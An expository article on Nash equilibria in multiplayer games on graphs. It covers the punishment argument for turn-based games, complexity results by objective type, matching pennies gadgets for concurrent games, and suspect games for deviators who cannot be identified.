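# Equilibrium existence problems in concurrent and timed games

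## What is the constrained existence problem, and how is it solved when players take turns?

Games on graphs model agents that interact repeatedly, with no fixed end. A token sits on one state of a finite directed graph, the players move it along the edges, and the infinite path it traces decides who wins. Computer scientists adopted the model to design controllers that work whatever their surroundings do. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) gives the example of a hydroelectric dam. One player controls when the dam releases water, an imaginary opponent controls the rain and the demand for power, and the engineer looks for a rule that avoids a flood whatever the opponent does. The two players want exactly opposite things (a zero-sum game), so the only question is which of them can force a win.

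In a system with several owners, such as a power grid with an operator, a few power companies and many consumers, each party has its own interests, which partly overlap with the others'. Usually no party can force much alone, so it is useful to ask which agreements hold up when each looks after itself. The standard answer is a Nash equilibrium, which consists of one strategy for each player such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. The existence problem is to decide whether a given game has a Nash equilibrium. The constrained existence problem is to decide whether it has one in which certain players win and certain others lose.

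### The definitions

An *arena* is the finite graph on which the players move a token. Every state has at least one outgoing edge, so the token can always move. In a *turn-based* game, each state belongs to one player, who picks the next edge when the token is there. In a *concurrent* game, all players choose actions at once, and the combined choice determines the next state. Turn-based games are the special case of concurrent games in which at most one player has more than one action to choose from in each state.

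A *play* is an infinite path through the arena and a *history* is a finite one. Player i has an *objective* Ωᵢ, the set of plays that player i wins. The *payoff* of a play is a list with a 1 for each player who wins and a 0 for each player who loses. With three players, (1,0,1) means that players 1 and 3 win and player 2 loses. A play can have several winners or none.

A *pure strategy* is a rule that picks one definite action after each history. In a turn-based game the action is just the choice of a next state, and the rule matters only after histories that end in the player's own states. It may depend on everything that has happened so far. A *strategy profile* σ contains one strategy for each player. Once the starting state is fixed, a pure profile produces exactly one play, its *outcome* out(σ). Write (σ₋ᵢ, τ) for the profile in which player i has switched to the strategy τ and everyone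 else has stayed put. Then σ is a *Nash equilibrium* when, for every player i and every strategy τ,

out(σ₋ᵢ, τ) ∈ Ωᵢ implies out(σ) ∈ Ωᵢ.

In an equilibrium, any player who could win by switching strategies alone is already winning. Winners have nothing to gain, so to check for an equilibrium, we only need to check whether any loser could win by switching alone.

This section's account of the constrained existence problem follows *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Infinite Multiplayer Games* (Ummels, 2008). Given a game, a starting state and two lists of bits x and y, the problem is to decide whether some equilibrium has a payoff that is at least x and at most y in every position. With x = (1,0,0) and y = (1,1,0), for example, player 1 must win, player 3 must lose and player 2 may do either. When x is all zeros and y is all ones, this is the plain existence problem.

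The constrained problem also includes the older question of who wins a zero-sum game as a special case. Suppose two players have opposite objectives and player 1 wins in some equilibrium. Then player 2 loses and cannot win by changing strategy, so player 1's strategy wins against every strategy of player 2. So player 1 wins in some equilibrium exactly when player 1 can force a win.

### Why ask for a particular equilibrium?

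A game can have both good and bad equilibria, so an algorithm that finds an arbitrary equilibrium may return a bad one. Brice gives a small example. Two people, Adélaïde and Barthélémy, get the chance to sign a document, one after the other. Both earn money if both sign, and neither earns anything otherwise. Both signing is an equilibrium, since neither wants to change. Both refusing is also an equilibrium, although both players would much prefer the other one. If Adélaïde alone changes her mind, Barthélémy still refuses and she gets nothing, and if Barthélémy alone changes his, he gets nothing because the document never reaches him with her signature on it.

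Ummels makes the same complaint about the first algorithm for finding equilibria in these games, which Chatterjee, Jurdziński and Majumdar published in 2004. It can return an equilibrium in which all players lose even when the game has another in which all of them win. An engineer designing a protocol to serve its users would have little use for an equilibrium in which they all lose.

### Five kinds of objective

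An algorithm needs a finite description of an objective, and most of the literature uses only a few types of objective. Each of the first four is defined using a set T of states.

- *Reachability*: the player wins if the play visits T at least once. A delivery robot has to get to the warehouse.
- *Safety*: the player wins if the play never visits T. The dam must never be in the state "flood".
- *Büchi*: the player wins if the play visits T infinitely often. A server must come back to the state "request answered" again and again, for ever.
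- *Co-Büchi*: the player wins if the play visits T only finitely often. A network may reroute its traffic a few times after a fault, but at some point it has to settle.
- *Parity*: every state carries a number, and the player wins if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Give "repaired" the number 0, "broken" the number 1 and "idle" the number 2. A machine that breaks down for ever but also gets repaired for ever wins, a machine that keeps breaking down after its last repair loses, and one that ends up idle for good wins.

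Büchi and co-Büchi objectives are parity objectives with only two numbers. The complexity results also involve three richer types. A *Streett* objective is a list of pairs (L, R), and the player wins if, for every pair where the play visits L infinitely often, it also visits R infinitely often. A *Rabin* objective is the opposite of a Streett objective, so the player wins if, for some pair, the play visits L infinitely often and R only finitely often. A *Muller* objective is any condition on the set of states that the play visits infinitely often. All eight belong to the *ω-regular* objectives, the class that finite automata reading infinite sequences can recognise.

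Büchi, co-Büchi, parity, Streett, Rabin and Muller objectives are *prefix-independent*, meaning that adding or deleting a finite beginning never changes whether a play is winning. This property will matter below, and reachability and safety objectives lack it, because a single visit to the warehouse, or a single flood, permanently decides whether the objective is met.

### The punishment argument

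One method is to take a play π that the players might agree on and check whether threats can deter them from deviating. Ummels traces this method to the "folk theorems" for repeated games, where a deviation triggers a punishment. According to *Nash Equilibrium in Generalised Muller Games*, the other players aim to punish the deviator by limiting her to what she can guarantee on her own.

The game defines a separate contest for each player i, in which player i tries to achieve Ωᵢ and the *coalition* of all the other players, acting together, tries to prevent it. The winning region of player i, written Wᵢ, is the set of states from which player i can force a win in this contest. A theorem that Donald Martin published in 1975 guarantees that the coalition has a pure winning strategy from every state outside Wᵢ. The contest is therefore *determined*, meaning that one side can always force a win.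 Martin's theorem applies to all objectives in the Borel class, which is much larger than the ω-regular class.

Suppose that the objectives are prefix-independent, and build a strategy profile as follows.

1. As long as the history is a beginning of π, the owner of the current state makes the move that π prescribes.
2. If the token ever leaves π, everybody looks at the last state that still lay on π. That state has one owner, say player i, and player i is the one who left.
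3. From then on all the other players follow the coalition's winning strategy against player i, for the rest of the game and whatever it does to their own objectives.

Suppose π never enters Wᵢ for any player i who loses π. If nobody leaves, the outcome is π, and a player who wins π has no reason to leave. A losing player i can only leave from a state outside Wᵢ, and no move available to player i there leads into Wᵢ, since otherwise player i could force a win by making it. The coalition therefore wins from the new state and player i still loses, so the profile is an equilibrium.

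Conversely, suppose that player i loses π but π passes through a state in Wᵢ. Then player i can follow π until that state and switch to a winning strategy there. Player i then wins however the other players respond, so π cannot be the outcome of an equilibrium.

Therefore, a play π is the outcome of a pure Nash equilibrium exactly when, for every player i who loses π, the play never visits Wᵢ. The rest of the turn-based theory builds on this characterisation, which reduces a question about infinitely many strategies and deviations to one about a single path and the regions it must avoid.

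The game between Adélaïde and Barthélémy is an example. Once she has signed, he can win by signing, so that state is in his winning region and "she signs, he refuses" is not an equilibrium outcome. She can refuse at the start in an equilibrium, because neither of them can force a win alone from there.

The argument holds even if punishing hurts the punishers. Barthélémy loses money by refusing, and the definition of a Nash equilibrium allows this.

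#### When the past counts

The condition stays the same for reachability objectives. A player who loses the play has never visited the target, so nothing in the past helps them win.

Safety objectives do need an adjustment. Suppose that Carla must avoid the state u, and that the play passes through u and then stays for ever in a harmless state w. The state w lies in her winning region, because a player who started there could stay safe for ever. But Carla has already lost, so she gains nothing by deviating at w. Condurache, Filiot and colleagues (2016), in *The Complexity of Rational Synthesis*, therefore require the play to avoid a losing player's winning region only until it first reaches a state that is unsafe for that player. The same idea covers any Borel objective if we require that, for each history h along π, no loser has a strategy that wins *given that h has already happened*.

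### A small game, worked through

Players A and B play a game with five states. At v₀, player A can move to v₁ or to a sink, where nobody wins. At v₁, player B can move to a or b. The sink, a and b each have only a self-loop. Both players have reachability objectives. A wins if the play reaches a, and B wins if it reaches b.

A can force a win only from a, because B chooses the move at v₁. B can force a win from b and v₁, but not from v₀, because A can move from there to the sink. The game has three plays.

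- The play that goes from v₀ to the sink has payoff (0,0). Both players lose, and neither v₀ nor the sink lies in anybody's winning region. It is an equilibrium outcome.
- The play through v₁ to b has payoff (0,1). A is the only loser, and none of v₀, v₁ and b lies in A's winning region. It is an equilibrium outcome as well.
- The play through v₁ to a has payoff (1,0). B loses and the play visits v₁, which lies in B's winning region. It is not an equilibrium outcome, since B would simply go to b.

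So this game has an equilibrium where B wins and one where nobody wins, but none where A wins. Each player makes at most one choice, so this is easy to check by listing all the profiles.

| A's choice at v₀ | B's choice at v₁ | Payoff | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| sink | a | (0,0) | no: A would go to v₁ and win |
| sink | b | (0,0) | yes |
| v₁ | a | (1,0) | no: B would go to b and win |
| v₁ | b | (0,1) | yes |

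The top two rows have the same outcome, but only one of them is an equilibrium. They differ in B's plan for a state that the token never reaches, and this plan is the threat. With the characterisation, there is no need to search for a threat, because a suitable one exists if the play passes the test.

### Every turn-based game has an equilibrium

The characterisation also gives a quick proof of the existence theorem. Let each player move in any way at all until the token first enters a state from which that player can force a win, and let the player follow a winning strategy from then on. Several players may make this switch during the same play. They don't get in each other's way, because a winning strategy wins against anything the others do. In the play that results, every player whose winning region the token has visited wins. Every loser has therefore never had a winning state, and the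 play passes the test. (For safety objectives, read "has never had a winning state before the first unsafe one".)

Chatterjee, Jurdziński and Majumdar proved that every turn-based game with ω-regular objectives has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, and the same holds for Borel objectives in general. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (2026) contrasts this with Nash's own theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium only if players may randomise. Alluwaym, Main and Schewe (2026) point out in *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* that the plain existence problem for turn-based games is trivial as a decision problem, because the answer is always yes. The difficulty of the constrained problem therefore comes entirely from the constraint.

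The argument uses three facts. First, everybody knows at once who deviated, because the state where the token left the agreed path has a single owner. Second, the contest between that player and the coalition is determined, so player i cannot force a win exactly when the coalition can stop player i. Third, the graph is finite. The threats also work on infinite graphs, by Martin's theorem, but on a finite graph an algorithm can list each Wᵢ state by state and limit its search to *lassos*, plays that follow a finite path into a cycle and then repeat that cycle for ever.

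### What it costs to decide

To compare problems, complexity theorists sort them into classes by the resources that an algorithm needs as the input grows.

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For co-NP the same is true of every "no".
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
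- EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time.
- A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class translates into it efficiently, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class itself.

P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXPTIME. The standard NP-complete problem is SAT. Its input is a logical formula made up of clauses such as "x or not y or z", and the problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied.

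The characterisation gives an algorithm for reachability. The algorithm computes each Wᵢ by working backwards from the target, adding a state when player i owns it and some edge leads into the set, or when another player owns it and every edge does. It then guesses a lasso and checks that its payoff respects the bounds and that it avoids the winning region of every loser. In the version where players also want to reach their targets quickly, a lasso of length at most (k+1)·n is enough for k players and n states, as Bruyère reports in *Nash Equilibria and Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Reachability Games*. The lasso is therefore a certificate of polynomial size, and the problem is in NP. Condurache and colleagues use the same method for safety, with their adjusted condition.

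For Streett objectives, which include parity, Ummels also gives an NP algorithm. This is a little surprising, because deciding whether one Streett player can beat an opponent is co-NP-complete. His certificate avoids that difficulty by listing the losers and, for each of them, a punishing strategy that depends only on the current state. Such strategies are enough for the coalition because its goal against a Streett player is a Rabin objective. Once the punishing strategy is fixed, the loser plays alone on a graph, and checking that a lone Streett player cannot win takes polynomial time.

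#### Why Büchi is easy and co-Büchi is not

Ummels solves the constrained problem for Büchi games in polynomial time. The algorithm computes each player's winning region and deletes the target states of the players who are required to lose. It then splits the remaining states into strongly connected components, the largest sets of states in which every state can reach every other. If a play keeps visiting every state of a component C forever, the winners are exactly the players with a target state in C. The algorithm discards C if a player who is required to win has no target state there. Otherwise it removes from C the winning regions of all the players who would lose. If this removes nothing, C is a solution for every starting state that can reach it without entering those regions. If it removes any states, the algorithm splits the remainder into components and repeats the process on each.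 The number of recursive calls never exceeds the number of states.

This greedy search works because a longer tour can only help a Büchi player. With co-Büchi objectives a longer tour can only hurt, so the search must choose which players will lose, and that choice can encode SAT. In Ummels's reduction, player 0 cycles through the clauses of a formula forever, picking one literal (a variable or its negation) in each. Every variable has its own player, who loses if player 0 picks the plain variable infinitely often. Whenever player 0 picks the negation, the variable's player may escape to a sink, where that player wins and player 0 loses. If player 0 keeps picking both x and "not x", the player for x is losing and will take the escape. So player 0 can win in an equilibrium only if its choices are consistent and therefore satisfy the formula.

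Condurache and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for safety objectives. In their construction, player 0 first chooses a value for every variable, and each choice is unsafe for the players whose clauses it satisfies. The token then visits the clause players one by one. Each can divert it to a state that is unsafe for player 0 or let it continue towards an end state that is unsafe for all the clause players. A clause player who is still safe will divert it, but one who has already lost has no reason to. Player 0 therefore wins in an equilibrium only if every clause player has already lost, which happens exactly when the chosen values satisfy all the clauses.

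With reachability objectives, the hard part is instead finding one path that visits every target. In *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games*, Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues (2015) turn a Boolean formula into a turn-based game. One player chooses a value for each variable in turn, and each clause player wins if the play passes through one of the literals in that clause. All the clause players can win together exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Threats hardly matter, since the clause players never move.

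#### The baseline

The table lists the turn-based results. The zero-sum column comes from Bouyer and colleagues. The other two follow Condurache and colleagues, who study the special case in which one named player has to win. They build on Ummels for the prefix-independent objectives. The upper bounds for any number of players also hold for arbitrary constraints.

| Objective | Who wins a two-player zero-sum game? | Constrained existence, any number of players | Constrained existence, fixed number of players |
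|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | P-complete | NP-complete | P-complete |
| Safety | P-complete | NP-complete | P-complete |
| Büchi | P-complete | P-complete | P-complete |
| Co-Büchi | P-complete | NP-complete | P-complete |
| Parity | in UP ∩ co-UP | NP-complete | in UP ∩ co-UP |
| Streett | co-NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rabin | NP-complete | in Pᴺᴾ, NP-hard and co-NP-hard | in Pᴺᴾ, co-NP-hard |
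| Muller | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

UP contains the NP problems that can be verified with exactly one valid certificate for each "yes" instance. A problem in both UP and co-UP is unlikely to be NP-hard. Pᴺᴾ contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it may call a solver for NP problems.

For reachability, safety, co-Büchi and parity, the complexity rises from that in the zero-sum column to NP-completeness because the number of players can grow. With k players there are only 2ᵏ possible payoffs, so an algorithm can try them all if k is fixed. For parity games, Ummels shows that the complexity depends on the number of players whose result the constraint leaves open. If that number is bounded, the problem is in UP ∩ co-UP, like ordinary parity games, however many players there are.

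Ummels shows that whenever a turn-based parity game with k players and n states has an equilibrium within the bounds, it has one that a finite automaton with on the order of k·n states can carry out. The automaton has to track the position on the agreed path, detect a deviation and store which player to punish. If an equilibrium in randomised strategies meets bounds made of zeros and ones, so does one in pure strategies.

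When players move simultaneously, several of them could be responsible for an unexpected state, and the game against the coalition may have no winner in pure strategies. Bouyer and colleagues therefore replace the simple threat with a *suspect game*, which tracks every player who could have caused that state. When players choose real-valued delays instead, the shortest delay determines the move, so no one knows in advance whose turn it is, and the clocks make the set of states infinite.

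## Why can a game with simultaneous moves have no equilibrium in pure strategies?

A turn-based game on a finite graph always has a pure Nash equilibrium, because one side can force a win in the contest between any one player and all the others. When players move simultaneously, sometimes neither side can force a win, and then the game may have no pure equilibrium.

### States, actions and a table

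A concurrent game, in the definition of Bouyer and colleagues, has these parts:

- a finite set of states, a finite set of players and a finite set of actions;
- for every state s and player i, a non-empty set Mov(s, i) of actions available to i in s;
- a *transition table* Tab, which gives a next state Tab(s, m) for every state s and every joint move m = (m₁, …, mₖ), a list with one available action for each of the k players;
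- an objective Ωᵢ for each player i.

Plays, histories, strategies and Nash equilibria keep their earlier definitions.

In a turn-based game everyone except the state's owner has a single action, so the table depends only on what the owner does.

If ten players have two actions each, the table for one state needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries, while a turn-based state with two outgoing edges needs two. Bouyer and colleagues count the whole table as part of the input, as does Bhaduri (2025) in *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games*, so "polynomial time" in their results can mean time exponential in the number of players.

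### Matching pennies on a graph

A token starts in state s₀, where players A and B each choose heads or tails. If the choices match, the token goes to a state called "same", and otherwise to one called "different". Each of these two states has only a self-loop. A wins if the token reaches "same", and B wins if it reaches "different".

| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays heads** | A wins, B would switch to tails | B wins, A would switch to tails |
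| **A plays tails** | B wins, A would switch to heads | A wins, B would switch to heads |

Only the choices at s₀ matter, so every pure strategy profile corresponds to one cell of the table. In each cell the loser could win by changing their own action, so the game has no pure Nash equilibrium. If both players toss a coin, neither can improve their chances, but that requires randomised strategies. The plain existence problem, which is trivial when players take turns, is therefore nontrivial here.

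Even a game with unlimited rounds can have no equilibrium in pure strategies. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) gives the example of a snowball fight. In each round, player 1 throws at the left or the right window while player 2 stands behind one of them. Player 1 wins with the first hit, and player 2 wins if she is never hit. If player 1 follows a pure strategy, the history determines every throw, so player 2 has a strategy that dodges all of them. If player 2 follows a pure strategy, player 1 can hit her in the first round. So for any pair of pure strategies, the losing player could have won by switching to another strategy, which means the pair is not an equilibrium.

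The turn-based test for equilibrium outcomes gives the wrong answer on matching pennies. Neither player can force a win from s₀. If both play heads, only B loses, and the play never visits a state from which B could force a win, so it passes the test. But B would win by switching to tails, so the play is not an equilibrium outcome. The test is valid only if the other players can stop B from winning whenever B cannot force a win, and here A cannot.

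### Who commits first

There are two separate claims here, and they differ in who has to commit:

- player i can force a win if *some* strategy of player i wins against *every* joint strategy of the coalition;
- the coalition can stop player i if *some* joint strategy of the coalition defeats *every* strategy of player i.

A game is determined if one of the two players has a winning strategy. Aghajohari, Avni and Henzinger (2019), in *Determinacy in Discrete-Bidding Infinite-Duration Games*, describe a winning strategy as one that a player can reveal in advance and still win. In matching pennies, whoever reveals a choice first loses, so neither player has a winning strategy.

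The second claim matters for equilibria. A strategy profile fixes what every player does after every history, including how the coalition reacts to a deviation. To check whether the profile is a Nash equilibrium, we then let the deviator choose the best reply to these fixed strategies.

A state is *undecided* for player i if player i cannot force a win from it and the coalition of other players cannot prevent one. With prefix-independent objectives, player i cannot lose in an equilibrium play that visits an undecided state. The other players' strategies for the rest of the game are already fixed, and since no joint strategy of theirs defeats every reply, player i has a reply that wins.

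A play may fail to be an equilibrium outcome even if the coalition could stop the loser in every state along it. If A has a third action in matching pennies, "quit", which leads to a sink where both players lose, then A can stop B from s₀ by quitting. But to reach "same" and win, A has to play heads or tails, and B then has a winning reply. So the agreed joint move must also give no player a profitable deviation. This problem does not arise in a turn-based game, because from a state where the coalition can stop player i, every move of player i leads to another such state.

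### Splitting a joint move into two steps

Most algorithms for zero-sum games are designed for players who take turns. One can apply them to a concurrent game between A and B by splitting each joint move into two steps. First A picks an action a, and the token moves to an intermediate state (s, a). Then B picks an action b, and the token moves to Tab(s, (a, b)). The intermediate states have no effect on who wins.

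The first mover, A, can force a win in the split game exactly when A has a pure winning strategy in the concurrent game. A pure strategy that wins the concurrent game does so against every possible sequence of B's actions, so it still wins when B learns each action before choosing a response. Conversely, if A can win while announcing every action, A can win with the same actions unannounced.

B, however, can force a win in split matching pennies but not in the original, because B can answer "tails" after hearing "heads". Bouyer and colleagues note that the transformation preserves only the first player's objective. The type of objective does not change, though, so a Büchi game stays a Büchi game, and deciding whether a given player can force a win has the same complexity in concurrent games as in turn-based ones.

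A test of whether a coalition can stop player i must therefore make the coalition move first. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* uses both move orders to test for determinacy. The concurrent game is determined from a state exactly when at least one side wins the version in which it announces its move first. If neither side does, the state is undecided.

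### Simultaneous moves that do no harm

Some concurrent games are still determined. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021), in *From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games*, examine the table of a single state, where one player chooses the row and the other the column. A labelling marks each possible next state as good for one player or the other. The table is determined if every labelling gives either a row that is good throughout for the row player or a column that is good throughout for the column player. The table below meets this condition, unlike matching pennies, although neither player controls the result alone.

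| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | x | x | z |
| **Row 2** | x | y | y |
| **Row 3** | z | y | z |

Each row and each column leaves out one of the three outcomes. If the row player likes two of the outcomes, she picks the row that leaves out the third. If she likes only one, the column player picks the column that leaves it out.

Bordais and colleagues prove that if every state of a two-player game has a determined table, then for any Borel objective one of the players has a pure winning strategy. This condition cannot be weakened, because any table that fails it can be used in a single state to build a game in which neither player has a pure winning strategy.

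Auctions are a natural example with more players. In a discrete-bidding game, the players have whole-number budgets and bid at the same time for the right to move the token, and the highest bidder pays the others. If a fixed ranking of the players breaks ties in each state, the game is determined for every division into two coalitions. It therefore always has a pure Nash equilibrium by the punishment argument, which applies because the bids are public and everybody knows who deviated.

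Whether a pure equilibrium exists can depend on the ranking used to break ties. Suppose four players have one coin each, and that in a two-way tie player 1 beats 4, 4 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. Players 1 and 2 play against players 3 and 4, and the side that wins the first auction wins the game. If only player 1 bids, player 3 can beat him by bidding too, and if only player 2 bids, player 4 can. Likewise, player 2 can beat a lone bid by player 3, and player 1 can beat one by player 4. With suitable rules for larger ties, either side would lose if it revealed its bids first, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, as in matching pennies.

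The link between determinacy and equilibria also holds outside auctions. Le Roux (2012), in *From winning strategy to Nash equilibrium*, shows that if the win-or-lose games on a given structure are determined, then games with many outcomes on that structure have pure equilibria, under some conditions on strategies and preferences. *Infinite sequential Nash equilibrium* (2013) extends this to any number of players who move in sequence.

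### Matching pennies as a gadget

Bouyer and colleagues use matching pennies in proofs. They place it in front of a game G, which turns a question about G into the question of whether the larger game has any equilibrium in pure strategies. Their theorems cover general preferences over plays, but the argument is easiest to follow when players only win or lose.

The gadget adds a new starting state s₀ and a sink s₁. Two chosen players each pick 1 or 2 at s₀. If the numbers are equal, the token goes to the sink and stays there, and if they differ, it goes to the start of G. Either player can therefore change the destination alone, whatever the other picks. No turn-based gadget could do this, because adding one to a turn-based G would produce a game that always has an equilibrium.

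#### From a guarantee to existence

The *value problem* is to determine what a player can guarantee whatever the opponents do, which in the win-or-lose case means determining whether the player can force a win. Let G be a determined zero-sum game between A and B. Suppose we place the gadget in front of G and change the goals so that B wins only in the sink, and A wins only if the token enters G and A wins there. The new game has a pure Nash equilibrium exactly when A cannot force a win in G.

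Suppose first that A cannot force a win in G. Because G is determined, B has a winning strategy there. Suppose both players pick 1 at s₀, and B follows that strategy if the token enters G. The token goes to the sink and B wins. If A switches to 2, the token enters G and A still loses. B already wins, so neither player can gain by deviating, and this is an equilibrium.

Now suppose A can force a win in G. If a profile leads to the sink, A can switch numbers, enter G and win. If it leads into G, B can switch numbers and win in the sink. So no profile is an equilibrium.

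The first half of the argument requires G to be determined. If G is itself matching pennies, neither A nor B can force a win, and the combined game has no equilibrium.

The reduction reverses the answer, so the plain existence problem is at least as hard as the *complement* of the value problem, provided that the new objectives belong to the same class as the old ones. The constrained problem requires no gadget. If B is indifferent between all plays of G, then A cannot force a win if and only if G has an equilibrium in which A loses.

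#### From a constraint to existence

Let G be any concurrent game, and suppose we want to know whether it has an equilibrium in which player C wins. Add a player D who has no choices inside G and wins whenever the token enters G. Let C and D play the gadget, with C winning in the sink. Then the new game has an equilibrium exactly when G has one in which C wins.

In one direction, suppose G has an equilibrium in which C wins. Let C and D pick different numbers, and then let everyone play as in that equilibrium. C and D both win, so neither gains by switching numbers, and nobody can gain by deviating inside G.

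Conversely, take any equilibrium of the new game. Play cannot end in the sink, because D could then switch numbers and win. So the token enters G, and the strategies from there on form an equilibrium of G. C wins in this equilibrium, because otherwise C could switch numbers and win in the sink.

D has to be a spectator because the argument works only if D prefers every play of G to the sink. A player who sometimes loses in G cannot have that preference when the only payoffs are 0 and 1. To require several players to win, Bouyer and colleagues stack one gadget per player, all with the same D. Each gadget adds two states and a few table entries, so hardness results for the constrained problem transfer to the plain one.

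#### Why upper bounds are different

The sink is an outside option. A player who gets less from G than the sink offers will leave, so the gadget can enforce a minimum payoff. Enforcing a maximum, such as "C must lose", would require some player to leave when C wins. C will not, because a winner gains nothing by leaving.

One could add another spectator, who wins exactly when C loses, and require that spectator to win. But if C has a reachability objective, the spectator has a safety objective, so the new game no longer belongs to the class under study. This problem does not arise for parity objectives, because the opposite of a parity objective is also a parity objective.

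For safety games, Bouyer and colleagues add a module after the main game in which player A makes a simultaneous choice with each of the players C₁, …, Cₙ in turn. Each Cᵢ must avoid a final state t, and A must avoid a final state u. Whatever strategies the other players have fixed, A can steer the token to t, so no equilibrium ends in u. But if the play is heading to t, any Cᵢ who has not yet lost gains by diverting the token to u. An equilibrium therefore exists only if every Cᵢ has already lost in the main game.

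That construction relies on the fact that a safety player who has lost cannot recover. Bouyer and colleagues had no similar construction for players who each want to meet several Büchi objectives at once. They showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether such a game has an equilibrium in which everyone loses, and left open whether it is easier to decide if the game has any equilibrium at all.

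## How do players punish a deviator they cannot identify?

When players move simultaneously, they may all see where the token lands without knowing whose move sent it there. For example, if two stations transmit in the same slot on a shared radio channel, their messages may interfere. A third station detects the collision but may be unable to tell which of the two broke the agreed schedule.

A strategy picks an action after each history, and a history lists only the states, so players can respond to a deviation without knowing who caused it. Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues defend this definition in *Concurrent Games with Ordered Objectives* on the grounds that agents in a large system may see only the overall effect of each other's actions. In a turn-based game, players can still tell who deviated because each state has one owner, but in a concurrent game any of several players might have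 caused the same unexpected state, and the others have to react in the same way whoever it was.

The usual punishment argument works only if the deviator's identity becomes common knowledge among the other players, meaning that they all know it, all know that they all know it, and so on (Berwanger and Ramanujam, 2017, *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring*). But exposing the deviator is not always necessary, because players who are unsure who deviated can try to punish everyone who might have (Bouyer, 2017, *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring*).

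### Two culprits and one threat

Three players, A, B and C, start in state s₀. A and B each pick 0 or 1 at the same time. If the picks are equal, the game moves to t and stays there, and both A and B lose. If they differ, the game moves to u, where C chooses between a, where A wins, and b, where B wins. The game then stays in the chosen state forever. C wins every play, so C never has a reason to deviate and is willing to carry out any threat.

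If all players can see the actions, A and B can agree to pick 0 while C plans to move to b if A switches and to a if B switches. Either deviator still loses, so this is an equilibrium in which A and B both lose.

Now suppose that the players see only states. When the token arrives in u, C knows that A or B switched but not which one, so C needs a single plan that works in both cases.

| C's plan at u | If A switched | If B switched |
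|---|---|---|
| move to a | A wins | B still loses |
| move to b | A still loses | B wins |

With either plan, one of the two gains by switching. The same happens if A and B agree to pick 1. A and B both lose only if the token goes to t, so no equilibrium has this result.

The game still has equilibria. Suppose A picks 0, B picks 1, and C moves to a. Then A wins and B loses. B cannot gain by switching to 0, because the token then goes to t, where B also loses. If C moves to b instead, B wins and A loses, and this is an equilibrium for the same reason. The payoffs (1,0) and (0,1) for A and B are therefore possible in equilibrium, while (0,0) is possible only when C can see the actions.

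In matching pennies, the obstacle was that neither player could stop the other. Here B and C together can stop A, because C can move to b, and A and C together can stop B, because C can move to a. But C cannot make both moves at u.

If C had a third option at u that made A and B both lose, C could choose it after any deviation. The result in which both lose would then be possible again, although C would never learn who had deviated.

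### Who could have done it?

To handle such cases in general, we need to know who could have caused an unexpected state. Bouyer and colleagues take the definition from Bouyer, Brenguier and Markey (2010), in *Nash Equilibria for Reachability Objectives in Multi-player Timed Games*. Suppose that the players should make the joint move m in state s, and that the token then arrives in s′. The *suspects* are the players who could have brought this about by changing their own action alone:

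Susp(s, s′, m) = { i : Tab(s, (m₋ᵢ, a)) = s′ for some action a in Mov(s, i) }.

Here (m₋ᵢ, a) is the joint move m with player i's action replaced by a. The action a may be the one player i already has in m, so if s′ is the state that m leads to, every player is a suspect. If s′ is any other state, the suspects are the players who could have led the game to s′ by changing only their own action. If no player could have done so, there are no suspects.

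Given a strategy profile σ, a player is a suspect for a history if they are a suspect for every transition in it, where m is the joint move that σ prescribes at that point. The set of suspects therefore never grows as the history gets longer. Suppose that an unexpected transition leaves A and B as suspects. If the token later goes somewhere unexpected from a state where only A has a choice, B is no longer a suspect. But if A does nothing unexpected after the first deviation, B remains a suspect forever.

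The same definition applies to infinite plays, and it matches the single-player deviations considered in a Nash equilibrium. Player i is a suspect for a play ρ exactly when player i has a strategy τ with out(σ₋ᵢ, τ) = ρ. If such a τ exists, the other players follow σ at every transition of ρ, so player i is a suspect throughout. Conversely, if player i is a suspect throughout, then for each transition player i has an action that produces it while the others follow σ. A strategy that plays these actions in order has outcome ρ.

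### The suspect game

Bouyer and colleagues turn the search for an equilibrium into a game between two new players, Eve and Adam. Fix a *reference play* π, a candidate equilibrium outcome. Eve tries to show that π is an equilibrium outcome, and Adam tries to find a profitable deviation. A position consists of the token's state s and the set P of players still suspected of deviating. P initially contains every player. Each round has three steps.

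1. Eve proposes a joint move m, with one available action for every player of the original game.
2. Adam sees the proposal and picks the next state s′. He *obeys* if s′ is the state that m leads to.
3. The new position is s′ together with the players who are both in P and in Susp(s, s′, m).

The set P of suspects can only shrink, so it eventually stops changing. Eve wins if none of the players left in P at that point prefers the new play to π. When players only win or lose, this means every remaining suspect who loses in π also loses in the new play. If no suspects remain, Eve wins automatically, because no single player's change of strategy can explain the play, and a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand changes by one player.

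Eve proposes first because she represents the strategy profile, which is fixed before the deviator chooses a reply. The suspect game is also turn-based, so with Borel objectives either Eve or Adam can force a win, even if the original game has states where neither side can.

#### The example again

Let π be the play from s₀ to t, where A and B both lose. To produce π, Eve must propose that A and B make equal picks. Suppose Adam disobeys and chooses u as the next state. A and B are then suspects, but C is not, because C has no choice at s₀. Eve now proposes an action for C. If she proposes moving to a, Adam obeys, and A, who loses in π, wins the new play. If she proposes moving to b, the same is true of B. Either way Adam wins, so π is not an equilibrium outcome.

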